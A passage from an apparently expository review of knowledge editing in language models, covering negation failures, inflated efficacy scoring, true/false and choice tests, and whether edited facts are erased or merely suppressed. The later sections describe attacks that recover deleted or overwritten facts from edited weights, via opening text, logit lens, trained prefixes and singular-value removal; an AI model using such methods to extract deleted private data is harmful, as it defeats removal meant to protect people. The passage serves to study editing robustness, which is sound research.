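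Comparing these rates with the editing results requires allowing for failed edits. On Multi-CounterFact with Llama 3, the edit target's rate after "is not" was 68 to 79 per cent of its rate after "is", depending on the method, which is between the two figures for unedited Llama 3.1. By this rough comparison, the edited models repeated their new answers after "is not" about as often as a similar unedited model repeats its old ones.

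The two studies are hard to compare because they used different model versions, facts and forms of negation. Yoon and colleagues pooled four forms, whereas Liu and colleagues used "not". Yoon and colleagues also had another language model judge whether two answers meant the same, so a synonym counted as a repetition, which it would not under exact match. The 30-point gap between PopQA and RippleEdits shows how much the choice of prompts matters even within one study. These differences are too large for the comparison to show whether editing affects how a model handles negation.

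The available evidence on the exact model used in the editing experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct, comes from a different task, detecting hallucinations. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took answers, summaries and other texts that were either faithful or false and inserted "not" to reverse the correct label. They then asked models whether each text contained a hallucination. The unedited model's accuracy fell from 76.5 to 55.3 per cent on question answering and from 78.3 to 45.0 per cent on dialogue. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

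In these tests and a third on summaries, Llama 3 correctly recognised 443 faithful texts before the negation and only 186 afterwards, while its correct detections of hallucinations rose slightly, from 398 to 422. The word "not" seems to have made it more likely to answer that a text was false, whatever the text said. This shows a general weakness with negation in that model, but it doesn't predict how the model would complete "is not", because repeating an answer is a different failure.

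How often an edited model outputs the edit target after a negated test prompt is weak evidence that editing created a shortcut, because much of this behavior may come from a weakness with negation that the model had before the edit.

### Why negation can work inside the model and still fail

A model may process "not" even when its output fails to reflect it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". For each pair they chose one answer that fits the positive prompt, y₊ ("frog"), and one that fits the negated prompt, y₋ ("dog"). All six were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

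Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer on 95.2 per cent of positive prompts but only 50.5 per cent of negated ones. Zhou and colleagues then asked a less demanding question, namely whether adding "not" moved the preference in the right direction at all. They called this sensitivity and defined it as the share of pairs for which

s(y₋ | negated) − s(y₊ | negated) > s(y₋ | positive) − s(y₊ | positive)

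where s is the score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Llama 3.1 had a sensitivity of 97.4 per cent. The negation almost always had the right effect, but in many cases the effect was too small to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers. Middle-layer attention, around layer 14 of 32, carries a representation of the negated idea to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", for example, its output favours "solid". Some later attention heads then promote words that often occur with the negated concept, such as "frog" with "amphibian". When the researchers blocked attention to the rest of the prompt from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. This result is for the best starting layer, so it may slightly overstate the gain, but all six models improved. The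 shortcut therefore existed in these models before any editing. Across OLMo 2's released training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts dropped early in pre-training and later recovered only in part.

An edited model can fail the negation test because the edit was so strong, even if "not" still shifts its answers in the right direction and by as much as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unedited model assigns "French" 20 times the probability of "English" after "is", and that "not" shifts the ratio by a factor of 40 against the current answer. "English" is then twice as likely as "French" after "is not", which is right. If an edit makes "English" 1,000 times as likely as "French" after "is", the same shift leaves "English" 25 times as likely after "is not", which is wrong.

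Editing methods usually search for a target vector that pushes the probability of the new answer towards about 95 per cent or more, well above what a model gives most true facts. Yoon and colleagues found that unedited models were also more likely to repeat an answer under negation when they were more confident in it. The link was clear on average across six open models, although its strength and shape varied. A model should therefore repeat a very confident answer under negation more often than an ordinary one, even if it learned that answer in the normal way.

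### How an edit could make negation worse

Yoon and colleagues' work also suggests a more specific way an edit could interfere with negation. They examined how the unedited Gemma 3 12B arrives at a different answer after "not". Several attention heads attend less to the words that identify the subject, such as "Spain" in the question about its capital, and so retrieve less of the original answer. Other heads strengthen the general category, such as cities, and units in the feed-forward blocks then promote particular members of it, such as "Paris".

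These changes were weaker when the model failed. In one head, the share of attention on the subject's words fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successful cases, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when the model repeated its answer. To test whether the weakness caused the failures, the researchers doubled the effect of "not" on 256 selected feed-forward units. In cases where the model had always repeated its answer, it now did so 58.6 per cent of the time.

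Locate-then-edit methods put the new value at the last token of the subject. In their study of excess attention, Wang and colleagues found that some heads give this token far more weight after an edit. The model has to reduce attention to the subject to process a negation. If the same heads are involved, edited facts would be harder to negate than ordinary facts held with the same confidence. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues studied different models from Yoon and colleagues, who did not study edited models.

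Yoon and colleagues' account differs from that of Zhou and colleagues, who put more blame on a competing mechanism in later layers than on a weak correction. This difference may come partly from the prompts. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is", the negated concept comes after "not", and the model can combine the two before it reaches the end of the prompt. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" ends with "not", so the model has to process the negation at the position where it predicts the answer.

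Both accounts imply that the failure lies mostly in how later layers balance competing signals, and those layers can be retrained. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences more after a negation, especially when its confidence in the original answer was higher. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1 to 96.6 per cent on PopQA, which supplied the training data, and from 46.9 to 85.0 per cent on the other five benchmarks. The model's general ability barely changed.

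Editing a model trained in this way would test the shortcut hypothesis much better. If the edited model still output "English" after "is not", its original weakness with negation could no longer explain the result. If the failures disappeared, the editing objective would not be their main cause.

Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can also improve how a model handles negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares how well models judge whether statements are true before and after this stage. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a simple classifier could perfectly separate true from false negated statements using the models' internal vectors, but the models' answers reflected little of that information. On a scale where 0 means the answers do not separate true from false, OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus scored −0.88, which means Apertus tended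 to judge true statements false and false ones true. Post-training fixed this where the base model had the problem.

Liu and colleagues edited instruction-tuned models, so the poor results of base models, which have had no post-training, don't necessarily apply to them. But the open models that Yoon and colleagues compared were all instruction-tuned too, so post-training evidently leaves many failures.

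### Edits made from negated sentences

In the other half of the editing experiment, the edit is negated but the test prompt is not, so the model can't fail by misreading a negation in the prompt. For example, if the edit sentence is that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is not English, the right answer to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" is still "French". AlphaEdit nevertheless made Llama 3 output the edit target, here "English", on 83.0 per cent of such prompts.

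This test also has a usable baseline, because an unedited model's score on positive prompts is the usual starting point for measuring efficacy. In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction of AlphaEdit, unedited Llama 3 8B preferred the false object to the true one in 7.8 per cent of CounterFact cases. After negated edits with AlphaEdit, the comparable figure on Multi-CounterFact was 95.4 per cent, so the edits clearly caused the change.

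The effect also appears on Wiki-CounterFact, where a negated edit led to the target after a positive prompt in 34.2 to 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 8.2 per cent for a positive edit followed by a negated prompt. In Llama 3, negated edits with positive prompts produced more unwanted targets than the reverse combination for all nine methods on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, zsRE, the results were mixed.

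A weak response to negation would produce this asymmetry. In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, the later layers output "English" on the mother-tongue prompt if the two entries of the value at the name add up to at least 9. Suppose "not" suppresses the answer a little, raising this threshold to 12.

- A positive edit can stop at (2, 7). The sum is 9, so the model outputs "English" after "is" but not after "is not".
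- A negated edit has to reach 12, for example with (2, 10). Any value that does so also passes the lower threshold, so the model outputs "English" after "is" as well.

In this example, a negated edit amounts to a stronger positive edit. The search has to overcome the suppression to make "English" appear after "is not", and the simplest way is to make "English" an even more probable answer to the ordinary question. Some results for Qwen2.5 fit this description closely. After negated edits on zsRE with AlphaEdit, the model output the target on 75.8 per cent of positive prompts and 68.7 per cent of negated ones, although it was edited on the negated wording.

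Words after the name cannot change the key, so the edited weights return the same value for "is" and "is not". To learn the negated sentence properly, the search would need one value that later layers turn into "English" after "is not" and "French" after "is". The findings on Gemma 3 12B suggest that such a value may be hard to find. In that model, the units that supply an alternative after "not" promoted similar candidates within a category even when the original answers differed. If Llama 3 works the same way, it has no natural place to store which language Darrieux does not speak natively.

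The objective contributes too. It rewards the model for outputting "English" after "is not" and contains no term that keeps "French" as the answer after "is". Adding the positive prompt to the loss, with "French" as its target, would show whether the search could find a value that produces both answers. Without that experiment, the result shows that the edit did not encode the meaning of the sentence used to make it, but not how much of the failure is due to the objective and how much to the way the model already handled negation.

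Editing in negated facts has also done little to improve how models handle negation in general. Seo and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert 1,000 negated statements into Llama 3, hoping it would judge negated text better. Accuracy on negated examples improved slightly, but accuracy on some of the original examples fell.

### Whether ordinary training has the same problem

If ordinary finetuning also turns "is not English" into "English", the failure would come from how language models learn from text in general, rather than from small edits in particular. Mayne and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Negation Neglect*. They finetuned a model on documents that contained a false claim and flagged it as false. The rate at which the model treated such claims as true rose from 2.5 to 88.6 per cent. Without the flags, it rose to 92.4 per cent, so the flags made little difference.

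This method changes many more weights than a minimal edit does, and it trains on whole documents. The result shows that even an edit that isn't minimal can make a model absorb a claim while losing the information that the claim is false.

Flagging a claim as false is different, however, from negating it within the sentence. A document that flags a claim as false can still state it in an ordinary affirmative sentence, such as "She won the race", with the warning elsewhere in the text. Training on that sentence raises the probability of its words. In "She did not win the race", the negation is part of the statement, as it is in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The figures for flagged documents do not show what finetuning does with negated sentences like these.

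Finetuning could in principle learn negated facts, because it can change the weights that act at the position of "not" and in the later layers. It could therefore raise the probability of "English" after "is not" without changing the answer after "is". A standard locate-then-edit method changes only how the model responds to the name. If finetuning does learn "did not win" correctly, the results for negated edits show a defect specific to editing. If it doesn't, ordinary training has the same defect, and the case against the minimal-change objective loses its best evidence from negation.

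Models can also learn to use information about whether a statement is reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) describes models finetuned in two stages on statements marked with tags that stood for a reliable or an unreliable source. In the first stage, the models could learn which tag went with useful statements. In the second, they absorbed new statements more when those statements carried the reliable tag. These tags are not negations, but the result shows that earlier training can affect how much a model learns from a statement. A standard edit includes no comparable training, because the search optimizes only for making the model output the target word, and every weight stays frozen until the vector is ready.

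## Whether high success scores show that the new fact was learned

A high efficacy score shows that an edited model can produce the new answer when prompted. A model that knows a fact should also be able to recognise a true statement of it and pick it out from a list of answers. In tests, edited models often do worse on both of these tasks, and on negated prompts, than their efficacy scores suggest. Part of the gap comes from generous scoring of efficacy, and part may come from weaknesses that the models already had on the other tasks before editing.

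### Teacher forcing

Many editing studies score answers with teacher forcing, a technique from training. The scorer gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer and checks only whether it predicts the next one.

Suppose an edit is meant to teach a model that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, and "New" and "York" are one token each. The edit fails, so the model still predicts "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which counts as wrong. The scorer then adds "New" to the prompt anyway, and the model predicts "York", as almost any language model would. The model scores 50 per cent for getting one of the two tokens right. If it had written freely, it would have answered "Paris" and scored zero.

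For a question q and a correct answer of m tokens, y₁ … yₘ, the score is

(1/m) Σₜ 1[ŷₜ = yₜ], where ŷₜ is the model's most probable token after q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁

In free generation, each prediction follows the model's own earlier tokens instead, so one wrong token can spoil all the later ones.

A model can earn part of this score without knowing the fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 zsRE questions to unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct and had another model judge the answers. About 33 per cent agreed with the dataset. With teacher forcing, the model predicted 40.6 per cent of the answer tokens on the questions it had got right and 37.6 per cent on those it had got wrong, so the score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A stricter version, which requires every token to match, gave credit for only 0.5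 per cent of the questions the model had got right, because a right answer can take many forms and the dataset lists one.

### Success under realistic use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such scoring choices matter in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited each model on questions it had answered wrongly. Each edit started from the original model. The edited model then wrote freely until it reached a natural stopping point, such as a full stop or a line break, and another language model judged the answer. Across six editing methods on Llama 2 7B, the success rate averaged 38.5 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for the same edits under the usual scoring.

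The average covers very different methods. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added modules, scored 1.2 and 21.6 per cent, while the locate-then-edit methods ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5 and 55.2 per cent. On CounterFact, ROME succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of cases in the three models tested. Realistic scoring therefore lowers the results for locate-then-edit methods much less than the average suggests.

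Yang and colleagues also varied the scoring choices separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. The table shows their results in per cent, from the usual procedure to the realistic one. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Scoring procedure | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
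| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| With a language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| With a natural stopping point | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

ROME's score falls by 42.9 points between the first row and the last. The instruction accounts for 13 per cent of that drop, teacher forcing for 18, the judge for 16 and the stopping point for 53. For MEMIT, the shares are 13, 28, 19 and 40 per cent, in the same order.

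These shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points, while letting the model decide where to stop lowered it by 47.6. Yang and colleagues consider teacher forcing the most serious fault because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. The two effects together account for about 70 per cent of the loss for both ROME and MEMIT.

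A model that loses marks for not stopping after its answer may still have learned that answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the edit target "April 1st" and then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both models gave the new answer first and failed because of the text that followed. The 38.5 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how many facts the models learned. It is also unclear how much editing contributes to the extra text, because Yang and colleagues do not report how often the unedited models run on in the same way.

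Later text does count against the edit, however, when the model returns to the old answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes edited models that do this after first giving the new answer, and Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that models with near-perfect scores are still prone to producing the original fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the first 50 tokens contain the new object and not the old one, a rule that does not penalize harmless repetition.

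Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked string matches by hand and found that searching for a string tends to count wrong answers as right. They also found that changing the metric can change which editing method ranks highest.

After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate on QAEdit was 0.1 per cent in all three models under the stricter scoring. The usual scoring gave only 3 to 11 per cent, so most of this failure comes from accumulated damage to the model rather than from the stricter scoring.

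### Judging whether the new fact is true

Better scoring of written answers still only tests whether the model can produce the edit target. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues therefore told edited models to act as strict fact-checkers and answer "True" or "False" from their own knowledge. Each prompt then stated the new fact, for example "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The edit target was already in the prompt, so the model couldn't pass by printing it.

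The edits were the same as in the positive half of the negation experiment. The ranges below cover the nine methods, in per cent:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 efficacy | Qwen2.5 true/false accuracy | Llama 3 efficacy | Llama 3 true/false accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 65.0–93.5 | 27.0–37.3 | 95.6–98.4 | 46.1–76.5 |
| zsRE | 62.8–96.5 | 45.6–55.4 | 93.6–96.4 | 60.0–70.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 6.4–61.6 | 12.9–18.8 | 65.1–78.3 | 45.8–65.8 |
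| MQuAKE | 14.2–72.4 | 11.9–74.1 | 77.9–96.7 | 16.3–34.2 |

Liu and colleagues consider the two tasks about equally difficult, so they take the gap as further evidence of shortcuts. The gap is large in most cases, but with AlphaEdit on Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 had an efficacy of 65.4 per cent and a true/false accuracy of 65.8 per cent.

The way they calculate accuracy makes the results look worse. They leave out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, because the edit can't take credit for them. But they keep statements that the model judged true before the edit and false afterwards, and count them as failures. Let a be the number of statements that change from false to true, b the number that stay false, c the number that change from true to false, and d the number that stay true. Then

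reported accuracy = a / (a + b + c)
share judged true after the edit = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

The reported accuracy can never be higher than the share of statements the model judges true after editing. In an invented example, a model judges 70 of 100 statements false before editing, and the edits change 35 of those to true. Of the other 30, 24 stay true and 6 become false. The model now judges 59 per cent of the statements true, but the reported accuracy is 35/76, or 46 per cent, because it leaves out the 24 that stayed true. Of the statements the model originally judged false, the edits changed 50 per cent to true.

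Liu and colleagues do not report how many statements they left out, but the omission is unlikely to explain the gap on Multi-CounterFact. With MEMIT, Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 37.3 per cent and an efficacy of 93.4. The omission could explain the whole gap only if the model had called about 89 per cent of all the statements true both before and after editing, which is implausible because the statements are false by design.

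A bigger problem is that the test has no controls. Every statement in it is one that the edit should have made true, so a model that always answered "True" would score 100 per cent. This may explain why Qwen2.5 had a true/false accuracy of 74.1 per cent on MQuAKE after editing with EMMET, although its efficacy was only 38.2 per cent and no other method's accuracy exceeded 16.8 per cent. Adding false statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is Spanish" would show whether a model had just become more inclined to answer "True".

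The results may also be biased in the other direction. The instruction to act as a strict fact-checker may make a model reject statements it would otherwise accept. The 2,000 edits may also have weakened its general ability to judge statements, as a much longer series of AlphaEdit edits did to Llama 3 in Suresh and Hariharan's study. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the unedited models, given the same prompt, accept facts they can already recall, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to editing.

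The results also contain some evidence in favour of editing. The test counts a success only if the unedited model had labelled the statement false. The edits changed Llama 3's answer in many cases, even though the search for the target vector does not optimise for the output "True". The effect therefore extends beyond the output that the search optimised for.

A high score does not necessarily mean that the model learned the fact, because a link between the name and the edit target could produce the same score. If a model tends to call a statement true when it ends with the word the model would have predicted, making "English" more likely after "Darrieux" will also make the statement seem true to the model. LTI makes MEMIT's search push the new answer less strongly. Adding it lowered Llama 3's accuracy on Multi-CounterFact from 64.6 to 54.4 per cent but hardly changed efficacy, which fits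 this explanation.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether an edited model would choose the new answer over its old one. They used 1,000 zsRE questions, such as who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. Before the edit, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered "Aubert". The edit target was the correct answer, John Russell Hind. After the edit, the model had to choose between the two names, though in another version it could also answer that it was uncertain. Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for cases where a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it.

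They tested AlphaEdit and two methods that do not follow the locate-then-edit approach. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to produce its weight changes, while UltraEdit calculates them without a training stage. The first three columns of results below give efficacy under different kinds of scoring, and the last gives how often the model chose the new answer, all in per cent:

| Model | Teacher forcing | Free writing, exact match | Free writing, judged by a language model | Chose the new answer |
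|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

The gap between writing the new answer and choosing it was largest for RLEdit, whose model wrote it in 72.5 per cent of cases but chose it in only 41.9 per cent, not far above the unedited model. With AlphaEdit, the two rates were almost equal. Gu and colleagues present surface compliance as a widespread problem, but they also conclude that AlphaEdit changes the model's memory effectively. The result therefore gives little support to the criticism of locate-then-edit methods in particular.

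Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly each edit favoured the new answer, using the difference

log P(new answer | question) − log P(old answer | question)

in the edited model. The average was 14.4 for AlphaEdit, 8.2 for RLEdit and 3.0 for UltraEdit. With natural logarithms, these correspond to ratios of roughly 1.8 million, 3,500 and 19. An RLEdit edit could thus make the new answer thousands of times as probable as the old one when the model wrote freely, and the model still chose the old one more often than not, or said it was uncertain. The methods rank in the same order on this measure as on choosing, so AlphaEdit may do well in the multiple-choice test mainly because it pushes the new answer harder.

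The new answers were also true, which helps to explain why the unedited model chose them in a third of cases. In a second round, Gu and colleagues edited the same models towards false answers. RLEdit's model chose the new target in 8.4 per cent of cases and UltraEdit's in 8.0 per cent, but AlphaEdit's chose it in 56.6 per cent. This is better evidence that AlphaEdit affects choices, because the model's original training is unlikely to have led it to choose a false answer. When a third round edited the models back towards the true answers, AlphaEdit's model chose them in 56.8 per cent of cases, down from 79.4 per cent after the first round.

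### The effect of supporting and contradicting passages

Gu and colleagues then added short passages to the prompt. Some supported the old answer, others supported the new one, and others argued for a third answer that was not among the options. The models chose the new answer in these shares of cases, in per cent:

| Passages in the prompt | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
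| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supporting the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supporting the new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Supporting a third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

When the prompt included passages supporting the old answer, AlphaEdit's model almost never gave the new one. Gu and colleagues interpret such shifts as a sign that edited memory is fragile and that editing makes a model more sensitive to its prompt. But the unedited model switched answers almost as often. When the passages supported the other answer, it gave that answer in 88.5 per cent of cases, so it kept its own in at most 11.5 per cent. AlphaEdit's drop looks larger than the unedited model's drop from 33.7 to 14.0 per cent partly because AlphaEdit started much higher.

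The way Gu and colleagues selected passages also favoured the old answers. The unedited model wrote passages supporting its own answer, and the researchers kept only those after which it gave that answer again, so they had already shown that these passages worked on the model. If the edited model returns to the old answer after reading one, the edited fact isn't necessarily weaker than an ordinary one.

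### Is choosing a fairer test than producing?

Multiple choice avoids some of the problems with written answers. The model doesn't have to match the dataset's wording or stop at the right point, and it has to choose between the old answer and the new one. But choosing the new answer doesn't rule out a shortcut. If the edit has tied John Russell Hind to the asteroid's name, that link could make the model more likely to pick his name from a list as well as write it in a sentence.

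Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the unedited model did poorly with its own answers. In a separate check with several prompt templates and only two options, it chose its own answer over the new one about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. AlphaEdit's 79.4 per cent is high by that standard. But the model's original answers were mostly mistakes, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't show how it would do on facts it knows.

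The test's format also affects the results. Reversing the order of the answers made little difference, but adding the "uncertain" option raised the share choosing the new answer from about 40 to about 50 per cent, although an extra option would normally draw choices away from the others. This unexplained shift is larger than the advantage of RLEdit or UltraEdit over the unedited model, so the test can't reliably show whether those two methods had any effect on choices. Gu and colleagues also report that both methods did worse than the unedited model, with many more "uncertain" answers. This contradicts the figures above unless the two results come from different versions of the test.

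In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 questions for each of three models, all of which the model answered wrongly before editing. They then asked about the same facts in yes/no and multiple-choice form, and the unedited models got some of these right. A correct answer in either form after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit taught the model the fact.

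Their tests also included rewordings and reversed questions. Across all five types of question, methods that change weights improved the average only slightly or lowered it. Placing the new fact in the prompt of an unedited model worked better. This shows that the models can use a new fact in these formats when it is in the prompt, so the formats alone are less likely to explain the edited models' poor results. But a model can copy an answer from its prompt, which it can't do when it has to recall the fact from its weights. A fairer comparison would use facts that a model learned in ordinary training and gives just as confidently in free writing. None of these three studies reports how often an unedited model judges such facts true or chooses them from a list.

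## Whether the old fact is erased or only suppressed

A model edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue may have lost the information that it was French, or it may still hold that information but favor the new answer. If the edit overwrote the fact, nobody should be able to recover "French" from the edited weights, but if it only added a trigger that overrides the old answer, "French" should return once something weakens the trigger. The old answer often does return when researchers weaken the trigger by adding text, removing weights or resetting attention. This is good evidence that the old fact was not completely erased, but weaker evidence that the new fact is superficial.

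### What a rank-one edit leaves in place

ROME's formula makes complete erasure unlikely because the edit doesn't affect keys orthogonal to C⁻¹k. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so the edit changes the response along one direction of key space and leaves the other 6,399 dimensions unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), and it sends the subject's key (2, 1) to (2, 7). Suppose that some text before the name shifts the key to (2, −1). Its overlap with (2, 2) is then 2 instead of 6, so the edit adds only (0, 2), and the matrix returns (2, 1). The later layers received this same value for the subject before the edit, even though the weights are still the edited ones. The match is exact in this example but would only be approximate in a real model.

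Other layers may also hold the fact, as Hase and colleagues suggested, and an edit to one layer wouldn't remove what they hold.

### Text that brings the old answer back

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, deleted facts with ROME and similar methods, then tried to extract them. They counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates, which is a sensible standard for private data but a lenient test of whether the model still stores the fact. Candidates read from intermediate layers with the logit lens included the answer 38 per cent of the time, and candidates from reworded questions included it 29 per cent of the time. When the researchers also trained the edit to remove the answer from intermediate layers, the logit lens attack's success rate fell to 2.4 per cent. How much of a fact survives therefore depends partly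 on the edit's training objective, though such defences worked less well against attacks they weren't designed for.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied edits that replace one answer with another. They call an edit superficial if the edited model f′ gives the new object o* on a prompt x but returns to the old object o when a certain text a comes first:

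f′(x) = o* and f′(a + x) = o

They used three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia summary about the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" The table shows the percentage of CounterFact cases in which Llama 3 8B Instruct then gave the old answer. Without the opening text, all four methods had an efficacy of 100 per cent.

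| Editing method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

In Qwen2.5 14B, the rates for MEMIT were higher still, at 66 to 79 per cent.

These rates don't show how often a randomly chosen edit would revert, because Xie and colleagues kept a case only if the opening text had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. Edits made with AlphaEdit or fine-tuning also reverted often, though neither method was used to select cases, so the weakness isn't limited to ROME, MEMIT and MEND.

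Another problem is that the opening texts all name the old answer. One edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, and the test repeats "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by". A model with no information about Cook might well continue with "Apple". The evaluation has no control that repeats a different name, such as "Google", to show how much of the effect is copying. In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, unedited models also switched answers when a passage supported the other one.

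### How the opening text takes effect

To find out how the reversal happens, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the opening text. They copied one internal vector at a time from the run with the text into the run without it. Vectors from the earlier layers at the subject's last token lowered the new answer's probability. Vectors from the later layers at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

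They drew two hypotheses from this. The first is that the opening text hinders the build-up of the new answer at the end of the name but does not build up the old answer there. The second is that attention in later layers brings the old answer to the end of the prompt.

The logit lens results supported the first hypothesis. In roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3, the opening text made the new answer less probable at the end of the name, but it still ranked above the old answer. A shifted key, as in the numerical example, would weaken the new answer in this way.

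To test the second, Xie and colleagues switched off the attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10 per cent. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer's final probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent, while the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. The largest shift was in Qwen2.5 7B edited with MEMIT, where the old answer's probability fell from 57.5 to 32.4 per cent and the new answer's rose from 12.2 to 26.1 per cent. The heads contribute to the reversal, but the old answer remained more probable than the new one in all six combinations of model and method.

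Xie and colleagues then split each head's output matrix into singular vectors, the directions that add up to its output. In one Llama 3 head, they took the 5 per cent of these vectors that mattered most for the old answer and decoded their combined output into words. The old answer was among the top five words in 64 per cent of cases, and the new answer in 5 per cent. Removing such vectors from the selected heads lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4 to 52.8 per cent.

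They conclude that these vectors encode the original knowledge. However, attention heads also copy words from earlier in the prompt, and the old answer appears there. A head that copied "Apple" from the opening text would produce the same results, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer came from the model's memory.

### Recovering old answers without naming them

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoided this problem. Their method, MEMENTO, places a prefix of 16 trained vectors before the prompt and leaves the edited weights alone. They trained one prefix to favour the old answers on 1,000 edits, then tested it on 1,000 edits to other facts, whose answers the training had not included. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 80 per cent of cases. When the researchers restricted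 the prefix to ordinary text tokens, the predictions matched in 49 per cent.

MEMENTO seems to work partly by bypassing the edit. Baser and colleagues measured the size of the edit's contribution, ‖Δk‖, at the end of the subject's name in models edited with MEMIT. The prefix reduced it by 82 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 87 per cent in GPT-J and 64 per cent in Llama 3. Because the weights had not changed, the reduction must have come from a different key, as in the numerical example. But the contribution shrank about as much for facts that did not return, so bypassing the edit isn't enough to recover the old answer.

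The prefix also helps unedited models. Averaged over all settings, it raised the share of factual prompts they answered correctly from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent, as judged by another language model. Under a stricter rule that required the expected answer to come first, the share rose from 21.1 to 50.9 per cent. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that the prefix partly teaches the model to begin with the answer. Some of the recovery after edits may therefore come from better answering in general.

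Baser and colleagues caution that recovering the old answers does not prove that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place in the model. Their result is still stronger evidence that the knowledge survives than the experiments with opening texts are, because one prefix brought back many different answers without containing them.

### Removing the edit from the weights

Other researchers have changed the edited weights themselves. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, needed neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. They wrote the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

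W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If ROME's update is larger than any piece of the original matrix W, the first piece of the edited matrix will be close to the update, and removing it will nearly restore W. This happened in GPT-2 XL, where removing one piece restored the original next token for 87.1 per cent of 310 edits, and removing 11 pieces restored it for 94.5 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, the update was spread over several pieces, so removing one restored the token for only 5.5 per cent of edits, while removing 15 restored it for 80 per cent. The best result for Qwen2.5 7B was 62.9 per cent.

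Removing the new answer was easier than recovering the old one. With 15 pieces removed, Llama 3 still gave the new answer for 6.5 per cent of edits and gave neither answer for about one edit in seven. For example, one edit changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and after the reversal the model answered "the United States".

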